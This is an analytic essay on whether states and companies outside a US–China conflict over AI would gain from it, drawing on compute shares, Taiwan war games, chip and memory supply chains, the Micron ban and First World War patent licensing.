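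Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, criticize research on AI and war for dealing almost exclusively with great powers. They worry more about smaller wars that could start a great-power war than about who would profit from one. They divide the risk into the rate of smaller wars, the chance that great powers back opposite sides, the chance that this leads to escalation, and the chance that nobody defuses the crisis. If each of these three chances were one in ten, one smaller war in a thousand would end in a great-power war. AI could raise all three by shortening the time for decisions and filling a crisis with false information. One of their examples is India and Pakistan, which now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time.

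### An example with computing power

Computing power is a convenient measure of AI strength because analysts can roughly count chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers working with the group Epoch AI, estimated that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for all other countries. These shares are rough because the data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and they reflect where the machines are rather than who owns them.

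Suppose that a war destroys half the capacity of both fighters and none of anybody else's.

| | Before | After | Share after | Loss that would bring it level with all outsiders together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 37.5 | 68% | 87% |
| China | 15 | 7.5 | 14% | 33% |
| All others | 10 | 10 | 18% | – |

The outsiders' share nearly doubles, but the United States still has almost four times as much capacity as all of them combined, while China falls behind them. A state at war that has s units of capacity falls level with outsiders who have o units when it loses a fraction 1 − o/s of its capacity. The bystander gain is therefore a weak restraint on a state with a large lead and a much stronger one on the second power.

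Outsiders would not act as one state, however. If the largest of them had 3 units of capacity, the United States would have to lose 96 percent of its own to fall to that level, and China 80 percent. Many of the others are also American allies, so the United States has little reason to fear gains by Japan or the Netherlands, while China has to consider that these countries might use their gains against it.

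This makes the RAND finding more worrying. If the most likely attacker is a leader protecting its monopoly, it also has the least to fear from bystanders. A second-ranked power that attacks to prevent a monopoly would run a greater risk of falling to third, but it may think second place will soon be worthless anyway.

How long the outsiders keep their gain depends on how quickly factories make new chips. The Epoch AI researchers found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months. Suppose that in the nine months after the war, the United States, China and the outsiders each add as much capacity as they had before it. They would then have 112.5, 22.5 and 20 units respectively. The outsiders' share would fall from 18 percent to 13 percent because the United States would buy most of the new chips.

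If the war stops chip production, nobody can rebuild, so the outsiders keep their 18 percent. They can't expand, though, because they depend on the same factories as the fighters. Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House volume, describes a supply chain in which American companies such as Nvidia work with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands to produce most of the world's advanced AI chips. A state with working factories of its own would be best placed to grow. If China could still make half its usual number of chips while production stopped everywhere else, and the war had spared its data centres, it would grow from 15 to 22.5 units in nine months, and its share would rise from 15 to 21 percent. That case is extreme, because the United States and South Korea also have advanced factories, but it shows that a fighter could gain more than the bystanders from the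 loss of Taiwan's factories.

The number of chips a country has is also a poor predictor of whether it could win a war, because the losses on each side would depend on missiles, hackers and air defences. The attrition rules used earlier for armies do not apply to computing power. A country with a fifth as many chips as its rival might be able to destroy far more than a fifth of the rival's chips.

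### Sabotage and strikes on data centres

A campaign of sabotage could benefit outsiders while doing them the least harm. If hackers ruined training runs in the US and China, trade would go on much as before, and outsiders would have time to catch up. If both countries lost a year, an outsider that had been eighteen months behind would end up six months behind. Companies in the EU, Japan, South Korea and India train their own models, so they could all benefit in this way.

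A state gains less from the conflict if it depends on the leaders' work. Many developers build on open models, which anyone can download, and the best of these are Chinese. When American and Chinese laboratories stall, the developers who follow them stall too. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the United States reach AGI first and then putting the technology to better use. China would then lose by sabotaging the leader, as would an outsider with the same strategy.

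Unlike the wars in Copeland's argument, sabotage may cause the attacker almost no losses. In the earlier notation, ℓ is close to zero, and the attacker doesn't become weaker relative to a bystander unless the victim retaliates. The main restraint on the attacker is therefore the victim's response. Mueller thinks small or ambiguous attacks might not provoke a serious one, especially if the victim couldn't prove who was responsible.

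The same uncertainty gives a third state an opportunity. Russia has skilled state hackers and a weak AI industry, so it has little to lose if the United States and China start damaging each other's AI projects. It could attack one side's projects and let the other side take the blame. In 1970 Soviet diplomats worried that a third power might set off a nuclear war this way. There is no evidence that Russia plans to do this, but a bystander that expects to gain from a conflict has a reason to cause one. Copeland's argument does not account for this motive. Mueller recommends better methods of tracing attacks, partly because they would not make either side feel less safe.

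Missile strikes would involve outsiders more directly, since companies and governments can run data centres abroad. The United Arab Emirates is building a very large AI campus with American partners. In March 2026, during the war on Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the Emirates and another strike had damaged a facility in Bahrain. A Gulf state that hosts American computing power might gain some of the work displaced from the United States or become a target without having joined the conflict.

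Mueller lists spare capacity in allied countries among the ways to make an AI industry harder to destroy. If the United States placed its reserve capacity in Japan or Europe, an attacker would have to strike there too, and would probably bring those states into the conflict. That would strengthen deterrence but put more countries at risk. Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to put resilience ahead of winning the race (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026). Greater resilience would also shrink the bystander gain, because the warring states would lose less.

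The six outsiders would have little reason to join a secret campaign openly. Japan, South Korea and European governments might share intelligence with the United States or help repair damaged networks. India and the Gulf states do business with both sides and would probably try to stay out.

### A war over Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Mueller points out that even in a war over Taiwan's future rather than AI, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions.

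The best-known public war game is *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They ran 24 simulations of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. The invasion failed in most of them. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships, and China lost most of its invasion fleet. Two carriers are 18 percent of the American total, and no bystander's navy comes close to what would remain. China's losses would matter more to its neighbours, including India and Japan.

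In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10.2 percent of world output, in the first year. Given that the United States produces about 26 percent of world output and China 17 percent, Bloomberg's figures imply that all other countries together would lose about 10 percent of their output.

| | Change in output | Change relative to the United States | Change relative to China |
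|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −6.7% | – | +12% |
| China | −16.7% | −11% | – |
| Japan | −13.5% | −7% | +4% |
| South Korea | −23.3% | −18% | −8% |
| All countries except the United States and China | about −10% | −4% | +8% |

On these figures, outsiders as a group gain relative to China but fall behind the United States. South Korea falls behind both, even if nobody attacks it. The RAND study *War with China* (2016) also estimated that China would suffer much more than the United States, with a year of severe fighting cutting Chinese output by 25 to 35 percent and American output by 5 to 10 percent. Federle and colleagues' historical data are consistent with this difference, since countries that fight away from home lose no output on average.

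The historical data suggest smaller losses for some outsiders than Bloomberg's average. The EU and India each import goods from China worth about 3 percent of their own output, a level of trade that is associated with a loss of about 2 percent in an average war. That loss figure is probably too low for this conflict, because few past wars threatened a product as hard to replace as advanced chips.

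The next table gives rough judgements about the six outsiders. The last column is the least certain, because governments would decide under pressure and might change their minds as the war went on.

| Outsider | Possible gain | Main loss or danger | Would it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A much weaker Chinese navy | Attacks on bases in Japan | Probably, at least by letting American forces use the bases |
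| South Korea | Demand for its chips if its factories stay open | Collapse of trade, and an attack by North Korea | Reluctantly, if at all |
| EU | Some ground on China | Shortages of chips and Chinese goods | With sanctions and supplies more than with forces |
| India | Less Chinese pressure on its border | Shortages of Chinese parts | Probably not |
| Russia | Greater Chinese dependence on its oil and gas | Lower income if world oil prices fell | By supplying China, more likely than by fighting |
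| Gulf states | Little | Oil sales to China | No |

Japan's decision whether to take part matters most. Cancian and colleagues found that American fighter aircraft could not take part effectively without bases in Japan. In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for using force to help an ally. Her statement does not commit Japan to fight, but China can't count on its neutrality. Japan can also apply economic pressure. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) notes that American allies such as Japan control key inputs to AI and can restrict access to their own markets.

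A war over Taiwan could cut off China, the world's largest oil importer, and leave sellers with oil they couldn't deliver. The Gulf states therefore could not expect the high prices that some exporters enjoyed during the war on Iran. Russia could still send China some oil by pipeline, and it would gain influence over Beijing even if its income fell. But years of fighting in Ukraine have left it less able to exploit a distracted United States.

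Copeland's two dangers are therefore greater for China than for the United States. A coalition is more likely to form with the United States than against it, and the US economy would probably lose less than the bystanders' economies. China could face Japan as well as the United States, and would lose ground to most of the states that stayed out. If these projections are roughly right, Copeland's argument gives China a good reason not to start such a war, but gives the United States a much weaker one.

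### An all-out war

If the war became nuclear, outsiders could gain a great deal relative to both fighters while becoming far worse off themselves. If the United States lost 90 percent of its computing power and China lost 95 percent, they would have 7.5 and 0.75 units left. The outsiders would have 10, which would raise their share to 55 percent. Of the three conflicts, only this one is likely to destroy enough US computing power to put the country behind the rest of the world.

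That share would be worth much less than it sounds. The war might well destroy the chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and the surviving chips would wear out with few replacements. Food could be a bigger problem. Xia, Robock and colleagues (*Nature Food*, 2022) estimated that soot from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people, most of them outside the countries at war, and that a smaller war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion. Other scientists dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. A war between the United States and China would probably fall between the two cases, because China's arsenal is smaller than Russia's but larger than India's or Pakistan's.

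Japan and South Korea would have little chance of remaining bystanders, because American forces operate from both. European members of NATO might have to decide within hours whether an attack on American territory obliged them to fight. Russia would have the most to gain by staying out, since it would be left with the largest intact nuclear arsenal. The United States and China might therefore not trust it to stay neutral. India would keep its arsenal but would be vulnerable to famine, as would the Gulf states, which import most of their food.

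The bystander gain adds little restraint here. A leader who is prepared to lose 90 percent of the country's data centres and the cities around them is unlikely to be deterred by the prospect of Russia or India ranking higher afterwards.

### How AI could change the argument

The bystander in Copeland's argument matters because it is still dangerous after the war. A large enough lead in AI might change that. In the earlier example, an attacker came out of a war with 40 units of strength and faced a bystander with 100. Suppose the bystander grows by 3 percent a year, while AI lets the winner double its strength every year. The winner catches up in about 17 months. If doubling takes the winner ten years, catching up takes about 23 years. A leader who expects explosive growth may therefore see exhaustion after a war as a brief and minor problem.

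The calculation assumes that the winner's AI industry survives the fighting and that nobody copies its advances. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and its use. If Mazarr is right, the winner would remain weak long enough to worry about its neighbours, and Copeland's argument would mostly still hold. Leaders' beliefs about the speed of growth may matter more than the true speed, since leaders have to decide before anyone knows it.

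Open models could lower the value of attacking a rival. A state can destroy its rival's data centres, but not the copies of a model that people have downloaded all over the world, and outsiders would keep their copies whatever happened to the states at war. Running the most capable models for many users still requires a lot of computing power, so the spread of models helps outsiders with data centres more than those without. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let others build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If they are right, a preventive war would remove one rival and leave several more to develop the same technology later.

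AI could also shorten the time to decide. American leaders in 1963 and Soviet officials in 1969 had time to sound out the other superpower about attacking China's nuclear programme. If a rival's AI were improving itself from week to week, an attacker might have no time for such diplomacy, and outsiders might have no time to form a coalition. Outsiders who foresaw this would have to choose sides earlier, as Russia did before 1914 when it expected Germany to defeat France within weeks.

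In an essay for Perry World House, Fearon doubts that AI will make wars quick. He expects better surveillance and targeting to favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. New weapons also need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. If he is right, a conventional war would last longer and the winner would lose more, so bystanders would gain more from it and have less reason to join.

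Fearon's main point is that a state without AGI could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and this applies to bystanders as well as to enemies. North Korea is poor and small, yet no great power can safely invade it, because it could destroy some of the attacker's cities. Better AI might help an attacker find submarines or shoot down missiles, but the weaker state could add decoys, missiles that change course or bombs smuggled into the attacker's territory. An attacker could never test a plan to destroy an entire arsenal at once, so it couldn't be confident that the plan would work. Rendall and colleagues reply that people may be no better able to foresee what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are to foresee what humans could do to them.

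The computing-power example gives Russia almost no weight, which understates its strength as a bystander. Russia has nuclear weapons and would remain one of the most dangerous states in the world after a US–China war. India and, within the EU, France also have nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states have none, so a victor with a decisive lead in AI could put much more pressure on them.

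If a war left the United States or China weaker than a bystander, nuclear weapons would still deter the bystander from invading, although the weakened country could lose markets, allies and influence. Copeland's argument that bystanders' gains discourage preventive war assumes that these gains threaten the attacker's survival. Between nuclear powers, they mostly threaten the attacker's rank and bargaining power, which is a weaker reason not to fight.

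## Firms outside a US–China conflict over AI

A country's rank and bargaining power in AI depend on a few companies, and several of the most important are based outside the United States and China. But a company has no army, and its home government can tax it, direct it or take it over. An attacker should worry about a company's gain from a war only if that gain strengthens a state the warring countries cannot command, and only if they cannot cut the company off.

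Governments use their power over companies in peacetime too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers warned that they would run short of chips. In November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control.

These sums can be large enough to matter to a state. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted, supply-limited business* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that SK Hynix, a South Korean memory-chip maker, had revenue of more than 100 trillion won ($75 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating margin of 80 percent. Over four such quarters, a 25 percent tax on that profit would bring South Korea about 80 trillion won, more than its 2026 defence budget of roughly 66 trillion.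 The profit came from peacetime spending on AI, but a wartime shortage could also push up chip prices.

### Suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines

TSMC is a contract chipmaker, which means it makes chips that other companies design. Its share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung's share at 5.9 percent and that of SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, at 5.4 percent.

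South Korea is much stronger in memory. DRAM is the working memory of nearly all computers, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips placed close to an AI processor. The table's second-quarter HBM shares come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), and its third-quarter DRAM shares come from 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026).

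| Company | Position in 2026 | Hold that the US or China has over it |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of contract chipmaking | China could attack or blockade Taiwan |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 37.8% of DRAM, 33% of HBM, 5.9% of contract chipmaking | Its Chinese plants need American licences |
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | 28.7% of DRAM, 50% of HBM | Its Chinese plants need American licences |
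| ASML (Netherlands) | Only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips | The light source for those machines comes from San Diego |

Surviving suppliers could not replace TSMC. Samsung would have to expand its contract chipmaking about thirteenfold to do so. It would gain mostly by charging more for the chips it could already make.

The memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix are in a similar position. They would need to raise their DRAM output by almost a third to cover the loss of Micron, their American rival, but they already sell nearly all they can make. Higher prices would help them only in part, because long-term contracts with price ceilings cover about half of all DRAM purchases. A war that ruined the large American cloud companies would also end their boom, which depends on those companies' orders and drew on them for the third quarter's price increases.

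ASML sells no chips, so market shares are a poor measure of its importance. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that no single measure of size can rank companies at different stages of chip production, because control over an irreplaceable input is a separate kind of importance. After a war, ASML's machines would help determine who could rebuild and would give the Netherlands real influence. But the United States could cut off the light sources its machines need, and the Dutch government already keeps ASML's most advanced machines out of China at American urging.

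South Korea and the Netherlands are American allies, so any gain by Samsung, SK Hynix or ASML would worry China more than it would worry the United States.

### The Micron ban

In March 2023 China's internet regulator began a security review of Micron, which then earned about a quarter of its revenue from China and Hong Kong. Samsung and SK Hynix were the obvious replacements. In April the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Washington had asked Seoul to encourage both companies not to fill any gap Micron left. The White House did not comment, according to The Korea Times' *US urges Korea not to fill chip shortfalls in China* (2023). KED Global's *S.Korea wary of tougher US anti-China moves for chipmakers* describes the request as the first known of its kind to an ally.

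The timing was bad for the Korean companies because a glut had wiped out most of their profits from memory chips. Brookings' *How South Korea sees technology competition with China and export controls* notes that they were hoping for Chinese sales to recover.

In May 2023 China barred Micron from supplying critical infrastructure. *Is China feeling pressure from its own ban against Micron?* (Jo, 2023) reported that China was by then calling on Korean chipmakers to fill the gap. The South Korean government denied a report that it would let them do so, saying it had not announced a formal position. The Taipei Times (2023) cited a person familiar with the government's thinking, who said it would not encourage them to take Micron's share. South Korea suspected that China wanted to divide it from the United States, and knew that Korean chip plants in China needed American licences. But China could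 punish South Korea for refusing to help, as it had for accepting an American anti-missile system.

The sales figures show no sign that the Korean companies held back. Samsung's exports to China rose by more than half in 2024, to 64.9 trillion won, and TrendForce reports that revenue at Samsung's Shanghai chip unit nearly doubled. However, TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix saw strong growth in China in 2024* (2025) attributes the growth to Chinese consumer subsidies and a recovering memory market. The export total also includes phones and televisions, and nobody has published figures for the sales Samsung took from Micron.

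By October 2025 Micron was planning to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China. Reuters' *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025) names Samsung and SK Hynix as beneficiaries, along with the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT, so part of the gain from China's ban went to its own industry. Tom's Hardware's *Reports suggest Micron is preparing to exit China's data center memory market* adds that recent American restrictions could make it hard for the Korean companies to gain more. Two months earlier, Washington had announced that it would end their standing permission to bring American equipment into their Chinese plants.

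Micron hardly suffered. Its sales in mainland China were $3.4 billion in its last fiscal year before the decision. In the third quarter of 2026, it sold that much DRAM worldwide about every eight days.

If the report about Washington's request is accurate, the US government cared about what a third party would gain, but for a different reason from Copeland's. It had little reason to fear a stronger Samsung. It wanted the ban to hurt China, and Korean supplies would have made it almost painless. In a war, too, each side might object to a neutral company's sales mainly because they kept its enemy supplied.

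### Developers and data centres in third countries

Companies elsewhere that train AI models or run data centres could win customers if American and Chinese services failed, but most of them need American chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, puts American output in 2026 at the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and that of China's Huawei at 62,000 to 160,000. A country that lost access to American chips could not replace them with Huawei's.

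American policy encourages this dependence. The magazine Phenomenal World (2025) describes a shift from restricting access to chips towards exporting a whole "American AI technology stack" of chips, data storage and models. Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026) calls the position of third countries "managed dependency", though open models still give them AI that is good enough for many purposes.

Ownership also changes how much a war would help the host country. In the earlier example, a war that destroyed half of American and Chinese computing capacity raised the outsiders' share from 10 to 18 percent. If American companies owned half of the outsiders' capacity and kept control of it, the share that outsiders themselves controlled would rise only from 5 to 9 percent. A host government could seize an American-owned data centre, but the American company could withhold new models, software updates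 and spare parts.

Access might also shrink just when it became most valuable. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a state seriously preparing for a war fought with AI would keep its best systems from third countries because they might pass chips on to the enemy or fail to keep out spies. A Chinese company that cannot import a restricted chip can also rent one over the internet from a data centre abroad. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced American AI technology.

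It is unclear how strictly Washington will enforce its controls. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers a middle path more likely than either a transactional approach to China or tough enforcement.

France comes closest to meeting the test. It has nuclear weapons, neither Washington nor Beijing commands it, and it has a leading AI developer, Mistral, in which ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025. But Mistral builds its data centres around Nvidia's chips. It could gain users and perhaps hire researchers during a short conflict, but it would run out of replacement chips in a long one.

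### Rivals inside a country at war

If an attack destroyed one American developer's data centres, other American developers could take over its customers and staff. Their gain would not make any outside state stronger, but it would mean that the attack set the United States back by less than the targeted developer lost.

The American industry has a lot of room for such substitution. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years. If the four American companies spent equal amounts and a war stopped one of them completely, the other three would still spend about 27 times as much per year as Alibaba. China's industry has less to spare, so losing one big developer could set it back further.

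Substitution would work less well if the attacker hit something all the developers shared, such as the electricity grid or their chip supply. The surviving companies might also refuse to share scarce computing power with a competitor, although a wartime government could order them to.

### What American companies gained from German patents

The First World War provides a rare measurement of what companies gain from an enemy's technology. Before the war, German firms held most American patents for synthetic organic chemicals. After Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917, the United States confiscated over 4,500 enemy-owned chemical patents. Between 1919 and 1926, a foundation acting for the government licensed 727 of them to American firms.

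Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used nearly 130,000 chemical patents to compare 336 narrow fields in which American firms received at least one licence with almost 7,000 in which they received none. Tariffs and better scientific training affected both groups, so the comparison largely removes their influence. American invention rose by about 20 percent more in the licensed fields.

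The effect took eight to nine years to reach full strength, because patents did not contain everything a firm needed to know. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make a gout drug by following a confiscated German patent. BASF had left critical details out of the patent application for its ammonia process, and American firms needed nearly a decade to copy the process.

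The United States was a belligerent by then, so the study measures spoils of war (g in the earlier notation) rather than a bystander's gain. One of its checks does bear on outsiders. French inventors, who could not license the patents under the American law, did not patent more in the licensed fields. This suggests that American firms gained from access to German technology, and that disrupting German business was not enough by itself to help others.

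Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the same licensing was associated with a 28 percent increase in invention in Germany, which makes it doubtful that the United States gained much relative to Germany. The American and German percentages come from separate comparisons, so they do not show that Germany pulled ahead.

As in the chemical industry, a company that obtained TSMC's chip designs and patents would still need years of practice to match its production. But a developer that copied a rival's trained AI model could run it immediately on suitable chips. A company in a third country could therefore gain far more quickly from stolen or open models than from captured chip technology.

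### Do companies make war less likely?

One argument that companies restrain conflict is that those that sell to or buy from both countries would lose business in a war, so they have good reason to oppose one. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) calls the Chinese market massively lucrative for Nvidia, which has opposed export controls. Some Taiwanese describe TSMC as a "silicon shield", since an invasion would cut China off from chips and give the United States a reason to help Taiwan. But TSMC's factories also make the island more valuable to whoever controls it.

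Companies also have to obey governments. In November 2026 Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and ruled out his return. It reinstated him after 11 days, citing input from senior levels of the US government. If Washington can influence who runs one of the world's most valuable companies in peacetime, it could certainly direct that company in a war. Washington has less control over where the chips go. ChinaTechNews reports that restricted Nvidia chips worth $10 billion reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military, although Huang testified that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

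Companies have more influence before a crisis, and they do not always use it to reduce tensions. *When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, describes technology firms as power brokers in the US–China "AI race". Much of the evidence is in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of the co-authors. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Opponents of a California AI safety bill used the same argument in 2024. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal.

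According to the article, China's main plan for AI emphasises using the technology throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. A later five-year plan cautiously promises to explore paths to general AI. If American leaders believe China is racing for a decisive advantage when it is not, they may expect a steep American decline that is not coming. In Copeland's theory, the expectation of such a decline is the main motive for preventive war.

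This evidence shows what companies said more clearly than it shows what effect they had. Officials had their own reasons to worry about China, and the companies disagreed with one another. Anthropic called for tighter export controls, while Nvidia wanted looser ones. Most of these companies are also American, so their lobbying is weak evidence of how ASML or Samsung would behave.

Tighter controls could raise the risk of war. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that a cornered China would look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. American developers that campaign for such controls could then help cause a war that would cut off their own supply of chips.
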